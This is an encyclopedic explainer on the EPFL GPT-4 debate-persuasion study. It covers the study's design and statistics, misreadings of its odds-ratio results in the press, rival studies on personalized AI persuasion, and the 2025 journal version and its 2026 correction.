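# The GPT-4 debate study by Robert West's group: publication, press coverage, criticism and later evidence

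## The debate experiment and its first results, March 2024

In the GPT-4 debate study, a randomized experiment, people in the United States debated online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce new text). In some debates, the opponent also had six basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues posted the study on 21 March 2024 as a preprint, a version that circulates before peer review, titled *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They reported that GPT-4 with those facts moved people toward its side more than human opponents did.

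Francesco Salvi is the first author, and the senior author is Robert West, a computer scientist who heads the Data Science Lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. West's EPFL staff page lists the second author, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, among his former doctoral students. The third author, Riccardo Gallotti, worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento.

By early 2024 researchers already had good evidence that language models could persuade people with a single message, a fixed text that the reader cannot answer. In experiments from late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, gave Americans short texts in favor of a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. Some texts came from OpenAI's earlier models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and others from lay people. Both kinds raised support by roughly 2 to 4 points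 on a 101-point scale, with no significant difference between them. The journal article appeared in 2025, but Stanford HAI had published the result in February 2023 in *AI’s Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023). Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3's articles with real ones from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's thesis, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

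There was less evidence on personalization, the tailoring of arguments to facts about the listener, and it was mixed. Campaigners who do this to many people at once call it microtargeting. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that ChatGPT messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no significant gain from tailoring in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which was already circulating as a preprint. All four of these projects tested written messages, whereas West's group wanted to study persuasion when the other side can reply.

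### How a debate ran

Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person could join only one debate and received £2.50 for a median of 16 minutes' work. Participants first filled in a short survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In *AI’s new power of persuasion*, EPFL's article on the preprint, West described this "scant amount of information" as a stand-in for the much larger amount that a model could extract about someone from social media.

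Every five minutes the software randomly assigned each person who had finished the survey to one of four conditions and found them a suitable opponent. It then drew a topic for each pair and randomly decided who would argue for the proposition (PRO) and who against it (CON), so many people had to defend a view they did not hold.

The debate itself followed a simplified version of the format in academic debating competitions:

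- Screening, 1 minute. Participants saw the proposition and rated their agreement from 1 to 5, without yet knowing which side they would argue. They also rated how much they had thought about the issue before.
- Opening, 4 minutes. Each side wrote its main arguments.
- Rebuttal, 3 minutes. Each side answered the other's opening.
- Conclusion, 3 minutes. Each side replied to the rebuttal or restated its case.

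Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the proposition again and guessed whether they had debated a human or an AI. The researchers then told them which it was. The study uses the difference between the two agreement ratings to estimate the persuasion effect, which is the change that a message or conversation causes in a person's stated agreement with a claim.

The four conditions combined two kinds of opponent with two levels of information. In the human-human condition, two participants debated without knowing anything about each other. In the personalized human-human condition, one of the two could see the other's six survey answers but not their name. In the plain GPT-4 condition, a participant debated the model, which had no personal information about them. In the personalized GPT-4 condition, the model's instructions included the participant's six answers. The human-human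 debates served as the human baseline against which the study compared GPT-4's persuasiveness.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a short prompt. They told it to pretend to be in an online debate, to keep each contribution to one or two sentences, and not to address the opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. In the personalized condition, they also listed the six facts, with "important!" beside political orientation, and told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to build arguments more likely to persuade this opponent. They told it not to mention any of the facts or reveal that it had them. They used a standard June 2023 release of GPT-4 and did no further tuning.

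They also barred participants from using AI tools, then read every debate and excluded those with clear signs of AI help or plagiarism. Otherwise, some of the human opponents might have been pasting in ChatGPT's arguments.

### From 60 topics to 30

The team started with 60 propositions so that the results would not depend on just one or two. They came from sources such as the website ProCon.org and the practice lists of a US debating association. A topic had to be easy to understand, broad, divisive and open to quick arguments on both sides. The team therefore excluded the Senate filibuster because it was too technical, and the human role in climate change because arguing about it takes data and research.

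Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another paid-task site, then rated the topics from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed with the proposition, how much they knew about it, and how easy it would be to debate. Each topic had 20 raters. The researchers dropped the 10 topics with the largest gap between the number of raters who agreed and the number who disagreed. From the remaining 50, they dropped the 20 that raters found hardest to debate.

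They sorted the last 30 by opinion strength, which is how far people's answers on a topic lie, on average, from the neutral midpoint of the scale. In symbols, for a topic *t* with *N* raters, where *A* is a rater's agreement score:

strength(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ |3 − *A*|

A topic's strength score is zero if everyone answers 3, and it is 2 if everyone answers 1 or 5. Each of the three groups had ten topics. The low-strength group included keeping the penny in circulation, the middle group included animal research, and the high-strength group included race as a factor in college admissions.

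Oddly, the sorting put abortion and the death penalty among the low-strength topics and school uniforms among the high-strength ones. Each topic had only twenty raters, and Salvi and colleagues found that the groups correlated very poorly with the strength of opinion that debaters reported. A topic's group made almost no difference to whether people changed their answer. Their starting opinion mattered more. People who began with a moderate opinion (a 2 or a 4) were more likely to move, in either direction, than those who began at neutral, while people at the extremes moved about as often as the neutral ones.

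### Scoring a change of mind

A rise in agreement from 3 to 4 counts as a success for a PRO opponent but a failure for a CON one, so the researchers recoded each answer as agreement with the opponent's side. An answer *A* stayed the same if the opponent argued PRO and became 6 − *A* if the opponent argued CON. For example, if someone was assigned to argue for school uniforms and their agreement fell from 4 to 3, their recoded score would rise from 2 to 3, one point toward the opponent.

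The statistical model then estimates the odds that people ended above each level of that scale (above 1, above 2 and so on), given where they started and which condition they were in. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The model estimates a single odds ratio for each condition against the human-human baseline and applies it at every level of the scale.

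The researchers counted scores from 710 of the 820 participants. They counted both people in an ordinary human-human debate, but in the personalized version they counted only the person whose personal information was shown to the opponent, since that person was in the same position as someone debating personalized GPT-4.

### The first results

| Condition | Debates | Change in odds against human-human | 95% interval | p |
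|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 150 | baseline | – | – |
| Human-human, personalized | 110 | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, plain | 150 | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, personalized | 150 | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% | below 0.01 |

The 95% interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally persuasive, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Only the result for personalized GPT-4 is significant. The odds that its opponents ended at a higher level of agreement with it were 81.7% higher than in debates between two humans, and the figure was nearly the same (81.2%) in the journal version, which had 900 participants.

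The other two rows support only weak conclusions. Plain GPT-4 may have been no more persuasive than a human or much more persuasive, since the interval reaches +76.6%. Humans with personal facts showed no gain and if anything did slightly worse, but this condition was 40 debates short when the preprint appeared. Before collecting data, the team had filed a preregistration, a public record of what they would test and how. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, says this plan committed them to the other three conditions and made this one depend on resources.

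Salvi and colleagues wrote in their discussion that language models significantly outperform humans on average "across every topic and demographic," but their table does not support that claim for plain GPT-4.

### What 81.7% higher odds means

The headline figure of 82% is an increase in the odds of ending above a given level of agreement, not in the number of people who changed their minds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of people would end above that level after debating a human. Their odds of doing so are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.817 gives about 0.78, which corresponds to a share of about 44% (0.78 divided by 1.78). GPT-4 with personal facts would therefore raise the share by 14 percentage points, from 30% to 44%. With the same starting point, the ends of the 95% interval correspond to shares of about 35% and 53%.

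The gap between odds and chances is small for rare outcomes and grows as outcomes become more common. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) warned about this in medical trials in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*. In their example, 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but the chance of survival is only 1.2 times as high on the drug.

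In the raw results, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position on the five-point scale. This shift, called backfire, occurred on average in every condition except personalized GPT-4, where people moved 0.14 points toward the model's position. The two averages differ by 0.36 points, and more than half of that difference comes from people moving away from human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspected that the format was partly responsible for the backfire, because participants wrote out their own side's case before reading the other and may have persuaded themselves. No group argued its side without an opponent or skipped the debate, so the experiment can rank opponents against each other but cannot isolate how far any of them moved people.

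### Did the personal facts do the work?

Although the preprint's title mentions only persuasiveness, its argument relies heavily on personalization, and the evidence for that is weaker than it first seemed. Testing whether the six facts helped requires comparing personalized GPT-4 with plain GPT-4, rather than with the human baseline. Salvi and colleagues originally reported, in the preprint and again in the journal, that the personalized version was more persuasive (p = 0.04). In September 2026 they withdrew the claim for the journal version. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced it to a calculation error and gave the correct value as p = 0.07, which is not significant. The personal facts may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

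The debate texts do little to explain the results. The researchers ran them through software that counts types of words, and found that GPT-4 wrote more analytically and relied more on facts, while humans wrote longer, more readable contributions and used "I" and "you" more. The prompt accounts for some of this, because it limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences. The researchers found hardly any difference between the personalized and plain versions of GPT-4. If the model used the personal information, it probably did so in choosing its arguments, which this kind of count would not show.

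Participants who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI about three times out of four, so it did not succeed by passing as a person. Those who debated a human did no better than chance at guessing whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

The human baseline is another limitation. The human debaters were paid volunteers typing against a clock, often for a side assigned to them by lot. Those given personal facts about their opponent had to absorb and use them within the same few minutes, which is easy for GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues raised both problems and tested one of them by checking whether people in human-human debates were more persuasive when they believed what they were arguing. They found no significant effect (p = 0.18), and the estimate was in the opposite direction. This is some evidence that assigning sides did not weaken the human debaters, but with 150 debates a real effect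 could easily go undetected. The result also does not show how GPT-4 would have fared against people who argue for a living.

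## Coverage of the preprint and the rival findings of 2024

Salvi announced the preprint on social media on 22 March 2024, and technology news sites soon reported on it. EPFL's Robert West made two media appearances on AI persuasion, on 15 and 16 April, according to an archive run by Swiss universities and public broadcasters. Much of the coverage repeated the 81.7% figure, and several outlets misread it. In the same months, other researchers published experiments in which tailoring had no clear benefit, or in which an AI model only matched human writers.

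### "Cambridge Analytica on steroids"

In EPFL's article on the preprint, West compared the result with Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that used Facebook data on about 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. He argued that connecting that kind of data to a language model would produce "Cambridge Analytica on steroids." He also said people would certainly use language models to try to swing the coming US election.

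That comparison is alarming only to the extent that Cambridge Analytica's methods worked, which is unclear. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, wrote that the firm's actual impact is hard to determine and that it most likely exaggerated its early claims. The debate experiment also differed greatly from an election, because participants argued about policy questions, not candidates, and gave their final opinion soon after the debate.

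West had better support for a narrower worry, that a campaign could give GPT-4 far more than the six survey answers and simple prompt it had in the study. Salvi and colleagues made the same argument in the preprint. The argument assumes that more data would make GPT-4 more persuasive, but they had compared only six answers with none.

The EPFL article also reported that GPT-4 outperformed humans even without personal facts, but omitted that this difference was not statistically significant. West was not surprised that human debaters did not benefit from the same facts, because he sees a model as "almost every human on the internet put together." The experiment did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is that the human debaters had limited time.

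### What news sites made of the 81.7%

The 81.7 percent figure is an increase in odds, but The Decoder, a site that covers AI, reported it in *A personalized chatbot is more likely to change your mind* as an increase in participants' agreement with their opponents. On a five-point scale, an increase of that size in agreement would raise an average answer of 2.5 to above 4.5. The actual gap between personalized GPT-4 and human opponents was 0.36 points.

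The rest of the article was more careful than many, reporting that plain GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant and listing the assigned sides, rigid format and time limits as limitations. It closed with a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The preprint is weak evidence for his prediction, since GPT-4's human opponents were not skilled persuaders.

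Cyber Daily's headline *ChatGPT's current iteration is almost twice as persuasive as the average human* (2024) contains a different error. The raw results do not support this ratio because the average effect of debating a human was negative, with people moving slightly away from their opponent's position. The headline also omitted that GPT-4 had personal information, though the story included it.

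DailyAI, another AI news site, wrote that personalized GPT-4 was 81.7% more likely than a human to convince its opponent. This confuses odds with probability. If the baseline probability is 30%, the same odds ratio makes the outcome only about 46% more likely. DailyAI also presented three example topics as the full set of debate questions, but there were 30.

The technology site New Atlas said in its summary line that GPT-4 was already better than the average human at changing minds and that the gap widened "the more it knows about us." The preprint could not establish the first claim for GPT-4 without personal information about its opponent. Testing the second requires an experiment that varies how much the model knows, and Hackenburg and Margetts had run one.

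The news also appeared in an AI monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor collects news reports about AI and sorts them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The entry from 15 April 2024, *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates*, is labeled "AI Hazard" because the news report warned of future manipulation but described no actual harm. An AI system wrote both the summary and the reasoning behind the label, and the OECD states that entries do not represent its official views. The entry adds no evidence to the preprint, and "Proven" in its title is a stronger claim than the preprint made.

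### GPT-4 with and without the reader's details

Hackenburg and Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether GPT-4 is more persuasive when given information about the reader. They recruited 8,587 people in the United States through Prolific. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, seven demographic (such as age, occupation and religion) and three political (party, ideology and political engagement). While they waited, GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words arguing for a position on one of four issues. They then answered five questions about that issue.

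The researchers divided participants at random into four groups:

- True facts (64%). GPT-4 tailored the message to one, three, five, seven or nine of the reader's own facts.
- No facts (16%). GPT-4 wrote the most persuasive general message it could.
- False facts (10%). GPT-4 tailored the message to facts that did not match the reader.
- No message (10%). These people only answered the questions, which gave a baseline for the other groups.

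The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position, compared with no message.

| Issue | True facts | No facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

GPT-4's messages persuaded people on every issue except renewable energy, where support was already very high. On average, the general message did slightly better than the tailored one, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.226). Working back from that p-value gives a range from tailored messages being about 3.6 points weaker to their being about 0.8 points stronger, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. On China sanctions and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly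 weaker than the general ones.

Giving GPT-4 more facts made little difference either. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points (p = 0.20), and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one. No single fact was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but the researchers found no such difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. With that many comparisons, the age difference may be due to chance.

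Hackenburg and Margetts suggested three explanations. The best arguments on an issue may appeal to most people, whoever they are. GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of particular groups poorly. Or its training may have pushed it toward the most common view within each group, so that a message for "a Democrat" relies on a stereotype that many Democrats find off-putting. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2024), Margetts said that the leaders of big technology firms had made "grand claims" about microtargeting by language models, and that the result went some way towards challenging them.

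### Anthropic's comparison with human writers

On 9 April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers studied whether newer models were more persuasive than older ones and how the models compared with people, but they did not study personalization.

They chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have fixed views, such as online content moderation and rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. Three people wrote arguments of about 250 words for each of the 56 claims, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Each Claude model wrote arguments of the same length using four prompts, including one for logical reasoning and one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

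The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated their support again. An argument's persuasiveness score was the average change in support among three readers, and a model's score was the average across its arguments and all four prompts.

Within each of two classes of model, scores rose from one generation to the next. Among the small, fast models, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Claude Instant 1.2. Among the larger models, Claude 3 Opus scored higher than Claude 2 and Claude 1.3. The human arguments scored higher than those by Opus, but the difference was not significant. Most readers kept their rating or raised it by one point. The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall, so a model's average score understates how persuasive it could be with its best prompt.

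As a control, the researchers showed people arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Ratings barely changed, which suggests that people were not answering carelessly. The control is a weaker check on whether they were trying to please the researchers. Someone who wants to seem open-minded can easily change their rating by a point on space policy, but would look foolish doing so on the freezing point of water. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants might have reported larger changes because they thought they were supposed to.

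Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) pointed out another gap in Anthropic's research, which had chosen less polarized issues and so left open how chatbots would affect the most heated debates of an election year. Anthropic cited the EPFL preprint as work on more divisive topics in interactive and personalized settings, and said it was extending its own research to dialogue.

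In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 messages from 24 language models on 25,982 American adults in June 2024. They found that larger models were more persuasive but that the gains shrank sharply with size, so the biggest models were close to a ceiling. The rise across Claude generations therefore might not continue at the same rate. This study also used single messages, so the ceiling may not apply to conversations.

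### Two studies in which tailoring worked

Matz and colleagues tailored messages to psychological traits, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had used mostly demographic facts. In seven small studies with a total of 1,788 people, they had OpenAI's models write advertisements and political appeals for particular personalities or moral outlooks. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were significant. Most of their measures were ratings of the message, and the results were weaker when they asked people how much they would pay.

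Simchon and colleagues asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite British political advertisements for people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. About 800 people in the United Kingdom rated each model's versions. People found ChatGPT's advertisements slightly more persuasive when the version fitted their personality. The result for GPT-3 was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). The researchers argued that even small effects could matter in a close election, but they measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

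### Why the results differed

Part of the conflict comes from different comparison groups. The preprint's 81.7% figure compares personalized GPT-4 with human debaters, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared GPT-4 with and without personalization. In the preprint's matching comparison, the odds were about 1.5 times as high when GPT-4 had the six facts as when it did not, a smaller and less certain gain than the headline figure. Anthropic's result fits the preprint's finding for GPT-4 without the facts.

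The comparison group also matters for the two studies that favored tailoring. Simchon and colleagues compared messages that fitted the reader with messages that did not, and so did Matz and colleagues in most of their studies. This comparison can make tailoring look successful even when a general message works better, as the NATO results in the Oxford experiment show. Messages based on true facts about the reader beat those based on false facts by more than four points, but both did worse than the general message. Matz and colleagues did include general advertisements in their last study. The personalized version raised what people would pay for a weekend in Rome by $117 but made no significant difference for sneakers.

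In a letter responding to the Oxford study, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that its null result was to be expected because it used simple demographic facts rather than rich psychological data. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that these are the data campaigns actually have. They agreed that their study did not show personalization to be ineffective in general. The use of psychological data may explain why Matz and colleagues saw gains that the Oxford researchers did not, but it cannot explain the EPFL result, because West's group also used demographic facts and party, and fewer of them than the Oxford researchers did.

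Personalization is more likely to help in a conversation, where a debater can answer the objections a person actually raises and knowing something about that person might help in choosing the answer. Hackenburg and Margetts themselves suggested that personalization could have larger effects in a dialogue. There was little evidence for this in 2024, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, later found neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

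Sample size could also explain much of the difference. The preprint had 150 debates with each version of GPT-4, whereas the Oxford experiment had roughly 5,500 people reading tailored messages and 1,400 reading general ones. Small experiments give noisy estimates, and the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the true effect. Distinguishing this from a real advantage of conversation would take a much larger experiment in which the same model talks to people with and without access to their personal details.

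## The Nature Human Behaviour version, its coverage and its critics, 2025

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the peer-reviewed version on 19 May 2025, a year after Salvi and colleagues submitted it. The reviewers included Sandra Matz and Jacob Teeny, who had both published evidence in favor of tailored messages. Robert West declared that he was a visiting researcher at Microsoft and had received funding from Microsoft and Google, and that neither company had a role in the study.

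### What changed after the preprint

The new title named GPT-4 instead of "large language models," which suits an experiment on a single model. The researchers had kept recruiting until April 2024 and finished the 40 missing debates in which a human opponent had personal facts. With these added, each of the four conditions had 150 debates, for a total of 600 debates and 900 participants, and the estimates barely changed.

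| Condition | Change in odds, preprint | Change in odds, journal | 95% interval, journal | p, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human, personalized | −17.4% | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, plain | +21.3% | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, personalized | +81.7% | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |

As before, the baseline is a debate between two people without personal facts. The close match is not a replication, because nearly all the debates were the same. The researchers also ran a linear regression, which suits a five-point scale less well but is easier to read. In that regression, the average shift toward personalized GPT-4 was 0.36 points greater than the shift toward a human opponent, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60.

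In the journal version, Salvi and colleagues dropped "significantly" from the preprint's claim that language models outperformed people across every topic and demographic, but the claim is still too strong. Each condition had only five debates on each topic. The preprint's demographic analysis adjusted for characteristics such as age and party, but did not test whether GPT-4's advantage held within each group.

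### Where the 64.4% comes from

The journal abstract introduced a new statistic. When GPT-4 with personal facts and human opponents "were not equally persuasive," GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time. Salvi and colleagues offered this as a more intuitive version of the main result, and it contains no new evidence. The figure follows from the odds ratio of 1.812:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

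To see why this works, imagine two people who start with the same opinion. One debates personalized GPT-4 and the other debates a human. Suppose again that 30% of people end above a certain level of agreement after debating a human. With an odds ratio of 1.812, the share after debating GPT-4 is 43.7%. There are then three possible outcomes for a pair:

- Only the person who debated GPT-4 ends above the level (30.6% of pairs).
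- Only the person who debated a human does (16.9%).
- Both do or neither does, which makes the pair a tie (52.5%).

GPT-4 comes out ahead in 64.4% of the pairs that are not tied (30.6 of every 47.5), but in fewer than a third of all pairs. The calculation is exact for a single level of agreement and approximate for the whole five-point scale. Among untied pairs, 50% would mean no difference, and the published interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a range from 55.8% to 72.3%.

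### How the number went wrong

Some of the confusion began with Springer Nature, the journal's publisher. In its press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, Springer Nature first described GPT-4 as more persuasive than humans "64% of the time," without mentioning ties. It later described GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents," which is wrong because it treats a share of comparisons as the size of an advantage.

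*Nature*'s news report, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, repeated the wrong version and omitted the personal facts from the sentence. One Slashdot reader titled a comment "64.4% more than zero?", which was a good question because people who debated a human had, on average, moved away from their opponent's position.

*‘Fascinating and Terrifying’* (Ticong, 2025), on the technology site eWeek, reported that AI wins 64% of online arguments. However, nobody in the experiment judged who won, and no participant debated both a human and GPT-4. Ticong then gave the AI's advantage as 81% when it tailored its arguments, as if tailoring had raised the figure from 64%. Both figures come from the same comparison, in which GPT-4 had personal facts about its opponent.

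Dolan's (2025) article for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, correctly reported the 64.4% figure with its condition. But PsyPost's blurb for the article incorrectly described ChatGPT's arguments as "over 64% more likely to sway opinions."

Some academic work also omits the condition. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a 2026 paper on medical chatbots, reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time and does not mention ties. It warns against applying the effect sizes to health, but it also cites the debate study, along with experiments on voting, as evidence that AI can sway people who "arrive with settled views." The debate study gives only weak support for that, because its result for the topics with the strongest opinions was not statistically significant.

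### Careful accounts and expert reactions

The Guardian's *AI Can Be More Persuasive Than Humans in Debates, Scientists Find* (Davis, 2025) was among the most accurate stories. It included the condition on the 64% figure, reported that GPT-4 without personal information performed about as well as people, and noted that the advantage was clear only on topics that did not elicit strong views. It did attribute the advantage to personal information, as the paper did at the time.

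Davis also quoted an outside expert, the Cambridge social psychologist Sander van der Linden, who cited research, some of it his own, attributing the persuasiveness of language models to analytical reasoning and evidence. He also cited a study in which personal information had not helped ChatGPT. His doubt about personalization looks stronger now that Salvi and colleagues have withdrawn their claim that it produced a significant gain. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, was more concerned about misuse, such as terrorist groups radicalizing teenagers.

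Three academics commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025). One of them, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, thought the findings would carry over to countries such as Spain. They might, but the experiment provides no evidence of this because the researchers recruited only in the United States, expecting most of the topics to mean little elsewhere.

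David Losada, a computer scientist at the Spanish research center CiTIUS, called the setting restricted and the sample biased. He also doubted that a real campaign could obtain facts such as people's ethnicity or party. Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which software inferred personal attributes from people's likes, posts and photographs, which partly answers this objection. But inferred facts will sometimes be wrong, and in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages based on false facts had about half the average effect of general ones.

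Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia welcomed the public data and code. He wanted researchers to test other models and the more usual situation in which a chatbot learns about its user during the conversation, neither of which the debate experiment had tested.

Salvi and colleagues urged online platforms to take countermeasures and suggested using language models to write personalized replies to disinformation, an approach their study did not test. Riccardo Gallotti's institute, FBK, said it was pursuing this idea in a project called AI4TRUST.

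### Were the human opponents too weak?

Salvi and colleagues also raised this objection, partly because some of the human opponents were defending views they did not hold. They first added the opponent's prior opinion to the statistical model, where it had no significant effect (p = 0.22). They then repeated the main analysis using only opponents who argued for a side they already agreed with. If insincerity explained GPT-4's advantage, the advantage should have shrunk, but the increase in odds rose to 122.8% (p = 0.03). The interval runs from 6.2% to 367.3%, so the true advantage over sincere opponents could be slight or very large. These checks weaken the objection, but the researchers agreed that settling it would take new debates between people who really disagree.

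Salvi and colleagues had no similar check for time pressure or lack of skill. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences per turn, but this was probably a smaller handicap. They suggested adding competitive debaters and political campaigners, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later ran such tests in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). Taken alone, the 2025 result applies to ordinary people debating under time pressure.

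Data cleaning is unlikely to have made the human side look worse. The team replaced 13 debates because of incomplete or unacceptable answers, such as nonsense or arguments of a few words, which if anything raised the standard of the human arguments. They replaced another 20 for signs of AI use or plagiarism. Those signs included very fast typing and a ChatGPT-like style, so the team may have removed a few unusually fluent people, but 20 debates is few compared with 600.

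### Two changes in one comparison

The headline result compares GPT-4 that was given personal facts with humans who were not, so both the opponent and the information differ. None of the experts quoted by the Guardian or Science Media Centre Spain mentioned this problem.

The published estimates imply that replacing a human with plain GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.219, and that giving GPT-4 the facts multiplies them by a further 1.487, for a combined factor of 1.812. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues gave the corrected estimate for the second change as +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They blamed the small number of debates in each condition and advised "caution in attributing the observed advantage exclusively to personalization."

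The correction is incomplete because it does not list any change to a later passage in which the researchers ask why personalized GPT-4 was "significantly more effective" than the plain version. It also keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Having that information multiplied the odds by 1.487 for GPT-4 and by 0.843 for humans, so the first effect is 1.76 times the second. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.05 for this difference, which is borderline evidence for the claim.

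Another comparison is more favorable to the study. When both GPT-4 and the human opponents had personal facts, only the opponent differed, and the odds were 2.15 times as high with GPT-4. The same rough method gives an interval from 1.4 to 3.3. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was more persuasive than these particular people when both had the same facts, but the experiment gives much less evidence about what the facts contributed.

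### Less persuasion or less resistance?

Debates backfired in every condition except personalized GPT-4, which makes "more persuasive" harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues reported this pattern and connected it with earlier findings that people can harden their views when they express them or meet disagreement.

That explanation fits debates with humans better than debates with plain GPT-4. The paper's averages for people who did and did not recognize the AI imply that the backfire against plain GPT-4 was close to zero. GPT-4 may have made better arguments, or people may have hardened their positions less against it, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

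### Topics with strong opinions

For the ten topics on which the preliminary raters held the strongest opinions, personalized GPT-4's advantage was 64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (p = 0.14). Salvi and colleagues reported that the effect was no longer significant on these topics, and Davis also reported this in the Guardian.

This result does not settle whether GPT-4 fails when opinions are strong. The estimate is not far below the overall 81.2%, and it comes from only a third of the debates. The grouping of topics was also poor, since it put abortion among the low-strength ones.

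According to the paper's note on its preregistration, the original plan had nine conditions, combining three kinds of opponent with three groups of topics. The researchers ran an optional extra condition, human opponents with personal facts, on every topic instead of a sample, and described the design as having 12 conditions. They disclosed the change, and it probably matters little because the headline comparison was in the original plan.

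But they also wrote that the originally planned analysis found a significant effect of personalized GPT-4 "across all topic clusters." They called this consistent with the main results, even though the main analysis has p = 0.14 for one of the three clusters. The two analyses may have used different reference groups, or the planned one may have pooled the topics in a way that made its estimates more precise. Until someone reconciles them, the non-significant result is safer to cite because the main text gives its estimate and interval.

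### Personalization without a trace in the text

The word counts had shown almost no difference between the personalized and plain versions of GPT-4, although adapting arguments to each person should change the text. The researchers also looked for persuasive strategies such as storytelling, which humans used more than GPT-4 did, and still reported no meaningful difference between the two versions.

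Salvi and colleagues still suspected that GPT-4 changed which issues it raised rather than how it wrote. On school uniforms, it might talk about cost with one person and discipline with another. The supplement includes example debates to illustrate this, but a few examples cannot establish it. A better test would be to have readers who don't know the condition label the arguments in every debate, and then check whether the arguments varied with the participant's age or party. For now, the lack of a trace in the text is also what one would expect if the facts about participants had made little difference.

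### Knowing that the opponent is an AI

Most people recognized GPT-4 as an AI, which matters if they treat a machine differently from a person. Participants who thought they had debated an AI had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent (p = 0.03). The pattern appeared even when the opponent was human. People who correctly believed they had faced a human moved an average of 0.29 points away from that opponent, compared with 0.10 points for those who suspected an AI.

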